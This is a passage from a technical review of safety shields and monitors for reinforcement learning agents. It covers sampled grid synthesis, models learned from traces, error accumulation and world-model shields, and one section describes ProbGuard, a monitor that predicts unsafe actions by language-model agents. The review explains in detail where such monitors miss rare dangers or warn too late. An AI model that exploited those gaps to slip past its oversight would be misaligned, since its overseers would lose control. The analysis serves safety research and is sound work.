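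Neither pre-shielding nor post-shielding repairs a missing transition, since the shield allows the same actions in both. But they rely on the shield to different degrees. The shield overrode even the best post-shielded ball agent about 34 times per run, and each time the agent's safety depended on the list of successors being right. A pre-shielded agent can learn to stay away from the edge of the safe region, but it may also discover a wrongly allowed action during training, which is harmful if it trains on a real machine.

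### What later tools changed

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), by Brorholt and three colleagues, aims to reduce the computation needed by changing the grid's coordinates. A ball with too little energy to climb back to 4 metres is bound to fail because it can no longer be hit. On a grid of height and velocity, the boundary of the region where this happens is a curve, which rectangular cells can follow closely only if they are small. If energy replaces height as a coordinate, the boundary is a straight line, and large cells fit it well. The algorithm converts each sample back to height and velocity, simulates as before, and converts the result to energy and velocity.

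According to the abstract on Astrid Horn Brorholt's personal website, the method outperformed the standard one by several orders of magnitude in three case studies. The researchers used knowledge of the system to choose the transformation in two of the studies and engineered one without that knowledge in the third. The improvement makes denser sampling practical, but sampling in the new coordinates may still miss some successors.

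*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) splits up the problem by computing a separate shield for each agent, which according to Brorholt cut the computing time from hours to seconds.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, turned the sampling method into an automatic tool. Coshy places samples at both edges of each cell, moving the upper ones inwards by a tiny amount, so it would catch the error in the example with steps of 1.2. It also allows a different cell size in each dimension. But automation brought some new ways to miss a danger:

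- **Random outcomes.** Coshy does not cover these systematically. It repeats each simulation a number of times that the user sets, and the paper warns that this can miss rare cases. With three samples per dimension in two dimensions and 20 repetitions, each cell and action gets 180 simulations. If an outcome has a 1% chance from every point in the cell, all 180 miss it 16% of the time. At a 0.1% chance, they miss it 84% of the time.
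- **Unsafe regions.** Coshy also uses samples to decide which cells break the safety specification in the first place, so a small unsafe region can lie between them. This does not affect the ball, whose violation is a separate "stopped" mode in the model.
- **Omitted variables.** Users can leave variables out of the grid to save time, and Coshy then fixes them at their initial values. If a braking model starts with an empty lorry and the user omits the load, the shield will assume an empty lorry's stopping distance.
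- **The edge of the grid.** By default, Coshy raises an error if a simulation leaves the grid. Users can instead declare everything outside safe, which gives a more permissive shield but is only as sound as that judgement.

The researchers tested Coshy's shields for the ball, the converter, a water tank and a race against the clock, and found no unsafe runs in 10,000 trials. In their caption, they report with 99% confidence that the shields are at least 99.47% safe. This is apparently a typo for 99.947%, which matches the interval they give for the ball. For the ball, they used a trained agent that tries to save hits, which tests the shield harder than a random agent would. But the test was 100 times smaller than the 2023 tests, and a shield that fails once in 100,000 runs would have a 90% chance of passing it.

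The adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues (2026) learn only the probabilities of transitions that the designer has already listed. If the designer took that list from sampled simulations, the shields would miss any successor state that the simulations missed.

Other researchers use more conservative methods to keep the guarantee. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) also uses a grid, but describes its procedure as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never approves an unsafe shield but may miss a safe one. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) learns bounds on the system's motion from data and computes two lists of successors. The longer list includes every cell that overlaps the outer bound, so it contains every real successor as long as the bound holds.

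The number of grid cells still limits these methods. The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes safe regions from data, but it is practical only for discrete states or a few continuous variables. The paper suggests estimating Lipschitz constants locally, so that a steep response in one part of the grid does not force a wide safety margin everywhere else.

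## Transitions missing or misestimated in models learned from traces

Designers who have no simulator to sample must build the model from traces, which record the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. A trace includes only the transitions that occurred while it was being recorded.

The basic method estimates transition probabilities by counting. If the traces record *n* occasions when the agent took action *a* in state *s*, and *k* of them led to state *s′*, the estimated probability of that transition is *k*/*n*. The resulting model can lack a transition because it never occurred in the traces. It can also treat a dangerous state and a safer one as the same state, and so underestimate the danger of the first. Even if the model has the right states and transitions, its probabilities can be wrong.

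### Events that never occurred in the traces

An event with a probability of 0.001 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never occurring in 1,000 independent samples. Only samples of the state and action that can produce the event count, so a million recorded steps spread evenly over 1,000 state-action pairs provide only 1,000 samples of each pair. If 100 of those pairs each have a dangerous transition with a probability of 0.001, the learned model will miss about 37 of those transitions on average.

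A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour by AI agents, adds 1 to the count of each transition that its domain rules allow. In the corridor example, where "left" slips two cells 10% of the time, twenty recorded moves without a slip would then give an estimated slip probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of zero. A shield with a 5% threshold would still permit the move beside the pit. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues tested adds 9 to each count, which gives 9/38, or 24%, for the same record. The shield would then block the move, but on a floor where nobody ever slips, it would also block the move until the record contained 162 moves. Smoothing applies only to transitions that the designer has listed as possible.

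Traces also lack actions that the agent never tried. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn a model while the agent trains and rebuild the shield as data arrive. Their shield treats an untried action as safe, because blocking everything unknown would stop the agent from exploring. As a result, the agent often has to experience a danger before the shield can block it.

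*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar assumption during training, but proposes that the permanent shield used afterwards do the opposite and treat every untried action as a violation. This rule covers untried actions but not rare outcomes of actions already tried. An action that the agent has tried 1,000 times counts as known, even if its one fatal outcome never appears in the traces.

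A cautious shield can preserve gaps in its environment model, because the agent collects no data on the actions that the shield blocks. Updating the shield more often does not reliably help. When Brorholt and colleagues rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes in their aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% when they rebuilt it every 2,000. In the gravity task, the more frequent updates lowered the rate from 8.2% to 0%, but left the agent with a negative average reward.

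### Different states merged into one

If the designer does not know what the states are, the learning algorithm has to work them out. The methods of Waga and Tappler share the same outline:

1. Arrange the traces in a tree, where two traces share a branch for as long as they agree.
2. Compare pairs of points in the tree by what happened after them.
3. Merge two points into one state if their recorded futures are compatible, and otherwise keep them apart.

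Merging states allows a shield to generalise. If the agent hits a wall in one place, the shield can block the same mistake in other places that behave similarly. But two states can look alike simply because the traces are too short or too few to reveal the difference.

Suppose a building has two corridors, each with a pit at the end. One has a wet floor, where the move "left" slips two cells 10% of the time, and the other is dry, so "left" never slips. The agent's sensors give the same readings in both. The traces contain 20 "left" moves from cell 2 of the wet corridor, two of which ended in the pit, and 180 from cell 2 of the dry corridor, none of which did. A statistical test based on Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound on the error of sample averages, would separate the two cells at the 5% significance level only if their fall rates differed by about 40 percentage points. The observed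 difference is 10 points, so an algorithm that uses this test merges the cells and estimates the risk of a fall as 2/200, or 1%. A shield with a 5% threshold then permits the move on the wet floor. If the traces had 180 wet moves and 20 dry ones with the same fall rates, the estimate would be 9%, and the shield would block a harmless move on the dry floor.

Waga and colleagues found that the standard version of their learning algorithm often blocked safe actions early in training, because it merges states unless the traces contradict the merge. Their version merges two states only if the traces contain the same, long enough sequence of events after both.

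A designer can also merge states before learning starts by leaving information out of the recorded states. In Wang and colleagues' example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their model records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. It therefore treats one minute away and nine minutes away as the same state, with the same estimated risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from such coarse states, so more traces would not fix these errors.

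### How wrong probabilities add up

Even if the model has the right states and transitions, small errors in the probabilities can add up to a large error in the predicted risk. The usual measure of the error at one step is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome.

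Fix a policy, and suppose that in every state the distance between the real distribution over next states, P, and the learned one, Q, is at most ε. Let V*ₕ*(*s*) be the real probability of a violation within *h* steps of state *s*, and W*ₕ*(*s*) the probability in the model. If *s* is unsafe, both equal 1. If *s* is safe,

V*ₕ*(*s*) − W*ₕ*(*s*) = Σ P(*s*, *s′*) · [V*ₕ*₋₁(*s′*) − W*ₕ*₋₁(*s′*)] + Σ [P(*s*, *s′*) − Q(*s*, *s′*)] · W*ₕ*₋₁(*s′*),

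where both sums run over the possible next states *s′*. The first sum is an average of the errors over the remaining *h* − 1 steps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The second sum comes from the error at the current step. It cannot exceed ε, because W always lies between 0 and 1. Each extra step therefore adds at most ε to the error, and since the error over zero steps is zero, the error over H steps is at most Hε.

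With H = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2, so a predicted risk of 1% could correspond to a real risk of up to 21%. If ε covers every action, not only those of one policy, the same bound applies to the lowest risk any policy can achieve, which is what a probabilistic shield calculates.

The bound is close to the worst case. If every step has a 0.1% chance of disaster that the model omits, the model predicts zero risk, but the actual risk over 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%.

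Reducing ε takes a lot of data. For a single state and action with two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, whatever the true probability. Jansen and colleagues use a ten-step horizon and cite the accumulation of model errors as one reason for keeping it finite. With ε = 0.001, this horizon lowers the bound to 1%, but the shield can then miss dangers that arrive after the tenth step.

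In practice, errors in a learned model often cancel out or affect states that the agent rarely visits. Brorholt and colleagues gave their shield the correct list of transitions and let it learn the probabilities. In most of their five tasks, this shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities.

### Shields that need only the list of transitions

An absolute shield tolerates wrong probabilities, as the corridor example showed, because a sequence of events is possible whenever every step has a nonzero probability.

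*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to agents that cannot observe their full state. The shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in. After each action, it computes which states the agent could have reached from that set and discards those that do not fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent would still have a safe way to continue from every set that could result. These calculations use the list of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

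How accurate the list of transitions must be depends on the specification. If the specification only forbids certain states, the list must include every real transition but may also include some that never occur. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) If the agent must also reach a goal, Carr and colleagues require the list to match reality exactly, because a transition that exists only in the model could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

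The researchers tested the shield in six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or evading a faster robot. Over 5,000 training episodes, an agent without a shield committed 3,153 violations on average, while the shielded agent committed none. The total was 1,867 when they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, and 27 when they phased it out gradually. These shields had the correct list of transitions, so the shielded agent's lack of violations confirms the theory but does not show how well the shield works with an incomplete list.

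An incomplete list could do more damage here than in a fully visible environment, because the shield also uses it to work out where the agent is. Suppose an agent in the corridor cannot see its position and the model lacks the two-cell slip. The agent moves left from cell 3 and slips to cell 1, but the shield's set contains only cell 2. The shield allows another "left", and the agent falls into the pit without slipping again.

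### Violations while the shield is still learning

Waga and colleagues tested their learned shield on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each method. They compared it with an agent that had no shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that also learns a model but does not merge states. The table gives the average number of training episodes with a violation.

| Task | Training steps | No shield | Safe padding | Learned shield |
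|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 500,000 | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 |
| Grid with a second robot | 100,000 | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 |
| Cliff walk | 200,000 | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 |
| Taxi | 200,000 | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 |
| Self-driving car | 200,000 | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 |
| Pavement robot | 100,000 | 374 | 428 | 273 |
| Car racing | 200,000 | 180 | 141 | 42 |

The learned shield had the fewest violations in every task, but the reduction ranged from 12% for the self-driving car to more than 99% for the taxi. In the cliff, taxi and racing tasks, the unshielded agents kept committing violations throughout training, while the shielded agents' totals rose more slowly. Safe padding did little in most tasks because it often found no safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

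Two of the counts are narrower than the specifications the shields enforced. The taxi shield was meant to prevent every collision with a wall, but the researchers counted only episodes in which the taxi broke down, which happens at random after a collision. The racing shield was meant to keep the car on the road, but they counted only episodes in which the car left it and kept spinning.

It is hard to tell how many of the remaining violations came from errors in the model. Some happened because the shield treated untried actions as safe. Others may have come from states that the algorithm wrongly merged. The self-driving car's shield, for instance, received the car's position only to the nearest 60-pixel square, but the car moves 30 pixels per decision when it drives straight, so two positions in the same square can differ in whether the next move hits a wall. Waga and colleagues did not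 test a shield with the true model, which would have helped separate these causes. They also removed any randomness that the shield could not observe, so the tasks contained no hidden rare events.

Fewer violations during training did not always produce a safer policy. In the grid with a second robot, the best controllers trained with the shield were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without one. The researchers attribute this to the shield generalising too broadly and blocking useful exploration.

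Tappler and colleagues did include randomness. They built 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles, using three layouts, each in eight sizes. The agent trained for 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, and after each round the algorithm learned a new model from all the traces collected so far. They repeated every experiment 30 times and compared the results with those of the same agent without a shield.

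In the "zigzag" layout, where the direct route runs over slippery tiles next to pits, both kinds of agent fell into a pit in nearly every episode at first. The shield made a difference from the fourth-smallest grid upwards. In that grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and their violations declined, while unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the largest grid, the number of violations still varied widely between shielded runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models may not have captured enough information about safety, but left this for later work.

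The shield made almost no difference in the "slippery shortcuts" layout, where agents learned to avoid the pits without help. It reduced violations in the larger grids of the "walls" layout, and results varied less between runs. The slippery tiles there are further from the best route, so the shield can work with less accurate probabilities.

The shield looked only two steps ahead and allowed any action whose chance of staying safe was at least 95% of the best available. An agent could therefore fall into a pit even if the model were perfect, so these violations are not all evidence of model error.

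### Opponents who change their behaviour

Some models have to predict what other agents will do. Jansen and colleagues tested their shields in *Pac-Man*, where ghosts chase the player, and in a simulated warehouse with several forklifts. They recorded how often an opponent took each available path, given the rough direction and distance of the shielded agent, and converted the counts into probabilities. A move an opponent never made in the recordings gets a probability of zero.

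The shield helped most when there were few ghosts. Over 300 training games, the share of games won rose from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. A game ends only when Pac-Man has collected every dot or a ghost has caught him, so every loss is a safety violation. The shielded agent therefore violated safety in 16% of games with one ghost, 60% with two, 93% with three and 100% with four. Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses against three or four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which was too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled.

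The ghosts in these games behaved as they had in the recordings. If opponents change their behaviour, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a ghost turned towards the player at 2% of recorded junctions but now does so at 30%. A move that leads to capture whenever the ghost turns then has an estimated risk of 2% and a real risk of 30%. More recordings of the old behaviour would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 30%. The Hε bound is uninformative here, because ε is at least 0.28 and the bound exceeds 1 over ten steps.

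Opponents can also become more dangerous by coordinating, even if each one keeps to its recorded habits. To save computation, Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk from each opponent separately and combine the results as if the opponents moved independently. Suppose a player has two escape routes and each of two ghosts blocks a different one 10% of the time. Independent ghosts would block both routes 1% of the time, but ghosts that always act together would do so 10% of the time.

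An absolute shield with a complete list of opponents' legal moves would stay safe however often they made each one. But in a crowded maze, such a shield may classify every starting position as unsafe.

### A monitor that learns from thirty traces

Wang and colleagues' monitor applies the same ideas to language-model agents. It learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state without separating the agent's choices from the environment's response. At each step, the monitor calculates the risk of a future violation and intervenes if the risk is too high. It can stop the agent, as a strict shield would, or add a warning to the language model's instructions and let it continue.

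The researchers tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 30 traces per task. Unsafe outcomes remained at every setting:

| Predicted risk that triggers the monitor | Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Above 70% | Stop | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Above 50% | Stop | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Above 30% | Stop | 5.20% | 20.31% |
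| Above 10% | Stop | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Above 10% | Warn | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Wang and colleagues do not break these outcomes down by cause, and most of them can be explained without any error in the model. A monitor that tolerates a 50% risk will let many violations through even if its predictions are perfect. The last two rows use the same threshold, so the gap between 2.60% and 14.07% is probably due to what the agent did after a warning rather than to prediction errors.

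The monitor also watched Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic offence. It warned before every violation, which the paper reports as a 100% detection rate, but some warnings came too late to be useful. With the threshold at 70% risk, one came 0.01 seconds before the car broke a red-light rule, while each check takes about 0.1 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 30% produced warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but also false alarms on every safe drive in the test.

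A danger that arises in one run out of twenty has a 21% chance of being absent from all thirty traces. The researchers calculated that a formal guarantee would need between 185 and 1,016 traces per driving scenario, and between 530 and about 100,000 per household task. They dropped smoothing for the driving models because it would have required an impractical amount of data, so any transition absent from the traces has a probability of zero. In those models, the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some changes of state have a probability below 1 in 100,000 per step.

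## Prediction errors in learned dynamics and world models

Counting transitions works only if the agent returns to the same states repeatedly. A car's exact speed and position almost never repeat, and neither do camera images. For such systems, designers fit a function to the data to predict the next state from the current state and action. The function outputs a prediction even for a state unlike any in the data, and the prediction alone does not show how wrong it is.

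### Correcting actions with a learned dynamics model

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, built a shield for systems that a few numbers can describe, such as a pendulum or a robot moving on a plane. Their method, SPICE, learns a model that predicts one step ahead. Before each action, it does the following:

1. Approximate the learned model with a linear one near the current state and proposed action, and add an error margin.
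2. Start from the requirement that the next few states must all be safe, and work backwards to find which actions satisfy it. The result is the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that still ensures safety in the model.
3. Choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

The paper gives the example of a car with a speed limit of 1. At each step, the speed changes by a tenth of the acceleration, plus an error of up to 0.01 in either direction. The car is travelling at 0.9 and the shield looks two steps ahead. With the worst possible errors, the two accelerations must satisfy

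0.91 + 0.1*a*₁ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1*a*₁ + 0.1*a*₂ ≤ 1.

If the car cannot brake, the largest permitted value of *a*₁ is 0.8, so the shield changes a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0.8. The speed after one step is then at most 0.99. But if the real error can be as large as 0.03, the speed can reach 1.01, which breaks the limit even though the shield set the acceleration.

Anderson and colleagues prove that the state at any step *i* within the horizon is safe with probability at least (1 − *q*)ⁱ, where *q* is the chance that a prediction misses by more than the margin. If *q* is 1%, the state after five steps is safe with probability at least 95%. The proof assumes that the learned model is accurate enough and that a permitted action always exists. SPICE calculates its margin from the gap between the linear approximation and the learned model, so the margin does not measure how far the learned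 model is from the environment.

The researchers tested SPICE on ten simulated control tasks, with nine training runs per task, a five-step horizon and a limit of 48 hours per run. They compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains the policy to keep violations rare without using an environment model. They also tested a version of SPICE that replaces the shield's calculation with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the long-term danger of an action. The table shows violations during training.

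| Task | SPICE | Safety critic | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| Road, 2D | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| Obstacle 2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| Cruise control | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with the safety critic. These averages are geometric means of the ratios for each task. Two tasks, mountain car and obstacle, account for most of SPICE's advantage over the critic. On the other six tasks with any violations, the critic had only about 9% more violations than SPICE by the same calculation.

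Some of SPICE's violations may have occurred at the start of training, when the agent had no model yet and acted without a shield. For the three tasks where the critic did better, Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may have been too inaccurate or that the danger may have been more than five steps away.

Anderson and colleagues also varied the horizon. In the obstacle task, a longer horizon reduced violations, as it did in the gravity task of Brorholt and colleagues. But in several tasks, including cruise control and mountain car, very long horizons increased violations. Anderson and colleagues explain that the model's imprecision accumulates with every step, until no action satisfies the safety requirement. In the speed example, each extra step adds 0.01 to the margin. With a ten-step horizon, a car that cannot brake is not allowed to accelerate at all, and with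 an eleven-step horizon no sequence of actions is acceptable. SPICE then switches to a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the agent safe. So imprecise predictions can cause violations even when they make the shield more pessimistic.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The estimate is typically larger where data are sparse.

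### How a world-model shield works

SPICE needs a short list of variables, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. A world model compresses such images and predicts how the compressed version will change. Researchers call the sequences it generates "imagined" trajectories. A typical shield uses them as follows:

1. Encode the latest image, together with a memory of earlier images and actions, as a shorter list of numbers called the latent state.
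2. Predict the latent state that follows the proposed action. Then let the policy choose another action, predict again, and continue for a fixed number of steps.
3. Use another neural network to classify each predicted state as safe or unsafe.
4. Repeat the prediction many times, with different random outcomes, and take the share of trajectories that contain an unsafe state as the estimated risk.
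5. If the estimate is above the risk threshold, give control to the fallback policy.

Latent shielding is the version by He and colleagues. In the grid world, their shield checked 20 two-step trajectories for each action. In the driving task, where a car must stop before a cliff, it checked ten six-step trajectories. If the shield rejected the agent's choice, it tried other actions, and if none looked safe, it picked one at random.

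The comparison with a shield that uses the real simulator, discussed earlier for finished policies, also covers training. The table gives the average number of violations over five training runs.

| Task | No shield | World-model shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed map | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid world, random maps | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 90.0 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
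| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 157.6 | 91.8 | 80.4 |

During training, the world-model shield prevented 45% of violations on the fixed map but only 8% on random maps, and the 8% reduction was smaller than the variation between runs. After training, agents on random maps averaged 4.50 violations per episode with the shield and 33.7 without it. The shield probably did worse during training because the world model was still inaccurate for much of that time.

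The shield was also inactive for the first ten episodes in the grid world and the first 60 in the driving task, so the training totals probably include violations it could not have prevented. He and colleagues delayed the shield because an untrained classifier might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then stop the agent from exploring and collecting the data needed to correct the classifier. In the first 100 episodes on the fixed map, agents whose shield was introduced gradually earned more reward than those shielded from the start.

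### Results in Atari games

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) developed this approach further. Its shield simulates 512 trajectories of 15 steps each and uses safety critics to estimate dangers up to 30 steps ahead. The fallback is a second policy that learns to minimise predicted violations. The shield aims to keep the risk over those 30 steps below 10%, but Goodall and Belardinelli reserve nine percentage points for errors in the estimate. The shield therefore accepts an action only if at least 99% of the simulated trajectories are safe, so at most five of the 512 can be unsafe.

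The shield was tested on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. All three agents in the table use a DreamerV3 world model. The middle agent has no shield but receives a penalty for violations, and the size of the penalty adjusts during training.

| Game | Forbidden events | No shield | Penalty only | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | Being hit, overheating | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
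| *Double Dunk* | Stepping out of bounds, shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | Crashing | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | Losing a life or energy | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | Being hit, running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with the unshielded agent. The shielded agent's best score was about the same in two games and higher in the other three. In *Seaquest*, the best score rose from 4,860 without the shield to 145,550 with it. Avoiding danger helps players score in these games, but Goodall and Belardinelli note that this will not be true everywhere.

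The weakest result is on *Enduro*, where the shielded agent committed a violation on 1.3% of steps. Two agents with neither a shield nor a world model, IQN and Rainbow, had fewer violations (129,012 and 108,000). The researchers do not know why but suggest that DreamerV3 may suit the game less well. With only one run per game, chance could also explain some of the smaller differences.

The games repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, so even a perfect world model might not have prevented every violation. The totals also include the start of training, when the world model, the critics and the fallback policy had learned almost nothing.

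### Results in continuous tasks

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) moved their experiments to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Using only camera images, a robot has to drive to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas and, in the second task below, fragile vases.

At first, the shield and the policy worked against each other. When a hazard lay between the robot and a goal, the policy drove towards the hazard, the fallback policy braked, and the policy drove forwards again. The researchers therefore added a penalty that teaches the policy about safety. They tried three versions:

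- a simple penalty for predicted violations;
- a risk-weighted version, which also reduces the influence of rewards for dangerous actions;
- a counterexample version, which also largely ignores rewards from imagined trajectories that contain a violation.

The table gives average violations over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The unshielded agent uses the same kind of self-adjusting penalty as in the Atari tests.

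| Task | Training frames | No shield | Shield, simple | Shield, risk-weighted | Shield, counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 13,937 ± 1,722 | 10,766 ± 2,877 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 30,673 ± 1,800 | 30,839 ± 4,647 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 28,639 ± 4,644 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 13,236 ± 3,294 | 14,500 ± 4,675 |

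Shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the unshielded agent, and the confidence intervals do not overlap with those of the unshielded agent. But the best shielded agent still had about nine violations per 1,000 frames, the usual length of an episode, though a single long stay in a hazard can account for several of them.

The shielded agents also earned less reward, with average returns between 9.2 and 10.6 in PointGoal2, compared with 15.8 for the unshielded agent. Because the shielded and unshielded agents used different penalties, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the shield. In a longer test of 10 million frames on PointGoal1, training became unstable with the simple penalty but remained more stable with the other versions.

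### What more trajectories can fix

A shield that samples only a few trajectories from its world model can misestimate the risk by chance. In He and colleagues' driving task, the shield checked ten trajectories and had a threshold of 15%, so it blocked an action only if at least two were unsafe. If an action's risk in the world model is 30%, there is still a 15% chance that the shield finds at most one unsafe trajectory and allows the action.

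More trajectories reduce this sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, *m* independent trajectories estimate a probability to within *e*, with confidence 1 − δ, if

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*e*²).

With 185 trajectories, an action's risk can be estimated to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, but this is the risk in the world model, which may differ from the risk in the environment. Suppose an action has a real risk of 30%, but its risk in the world model is only 2% because the model underestimates how slippery the floor is. With 185 trajectories, the estimate will be at most 12% with 95% confidence. Using 18,445 trajectories narrows the range to between 1% and 3%, which is closer to the model's 2% but still far from the real 30%.

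To extend the guarantee to the environment, Goodall and Belardinelli also assume a limit on the world model's one-step error in every state. In their settings, the shield allows a total error of 0.09 in its estimate. With 512 trajectories, sampling can make an action look safer than it is in the model by up to 0.067, at 99% confidence, which leaves about 0.023 for the model's own errors. By the Hε bound, a horizon of 30 steps then requires a one-step error below 0.0008.

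Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their assumption is strong, and neither of their papers measures this error. The proof in the 2023 paper also understates how quickly the errors add up. In the earlier example, where the model omits a 0.1% risk at each of 200 steps, the proof allows for a difference of 10 percentage points, but the actual difference is 18.1. The 2024 paper corrects this by requiring one-step errors half as large.

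Replaying a violation can help locate the error. Researchers can first encode the image of the actual violation and run the classifier on it. If the classifier labels the state safe, the classifier or the encoding is at fault. If it labels the state unsafe, they can check the world model's predictions from the last state that still had a safe action, as with any other shield. Goodall and Belardinelli, like He and colleagues, report only total violations, so their results do not show how many each type of error caused.

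### Errors that grow with each prediction

Each prediction in an imagined trajectory starts from the previous one, so errors carry over. Suppose that every prediction adds an error of one millimetre to a robot's position, and that the robot's motion multiplies any existing error by *L* at each step. After *h* steps, the total error can reach

1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ʰ⁻¹ millimetres.

If *L* is 1, this comes to 15 millimetres after 15 steps. If *L* is 1.2, it is 72 millimetres after 15 steps and about 1.2 metres after 30. The Hε bound doesn't help here, because if the robot and the model are both deterministic and the model is always slightly off, the predicted state never exactly matches the real one, and ε is 1.

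One solution is to keep trajectories short. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* therefore limits them to 15 steps and uses safety critics to account for what happens after that. The paper's example is a robot on a grid next to a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. A shield that looks two squares ahead does not detect that stepping onto the belt is fatal. A safety critic can learn that the belt is dangerous, so the shield can block the step without predicting the whole path to the acid.

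The critic still depends on the world model because it learns from imagined trajectories. If the model wrongly predicts that the belt stops short of the acid, the critic will learn that the belt is safe.

### Too few unsafe examples

Even if the world model predicts the future perfectly, the classifier can fail to recognise an unsafe state. Violations are often rare in the training data. If one state in 1,000 is unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe is right 99.9% of the time. He et al. tried to counter this by weighting violations three times as heavily as safe states in training, but weighting cannot add kinds of violations that are missing from the data.

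A successful shield worsens the shortage of data on unsafe states by keeping the agent out of them. He et al. gave three trained world models the same starting image and ten actions, then compared the predicted images. The model from the agent with the world-model shield looked the most accurate. They suggest that the model trained alongside the simulator-based shield did worse because its agent had never entered an unsafe state. This is weak evidence, since they judged the images by eye. But they accept that their own agent has to enter some unsafe states during training to learn what to avoid, unless it can learn from existing data first.

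Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the yes-or-no classifier with a network that predicts a cost, which should be 10 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The shield adds up the costs along each imagined trajectory, giving slightly less weight to later ones, and counts the trajectory as unsafe if the total reaches about 9.17. Several uncertain predictions in a row can therefore trigger a warning, but a single state that is probably unsafe may not. If the network gives one state a 90% probability of being unsafe and the others a probability of zero, the expected cost is 9, and the trajectory counts as safe unless the safety critics add enough to the total.

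### States outside the training data

Some world models learn only from recorded data, so exploration never corrects their errors. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used such models to prevent accidents that are hard to define mathematically, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. A classifier can learn to recognize a spill from images that people have labeled.

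Their safety filter does not estimate the risk of the agent's current policy. Instead, it asks how close the robot would come to failure if it did its best to stay safe from now on. For a latent state *z*, the answer is

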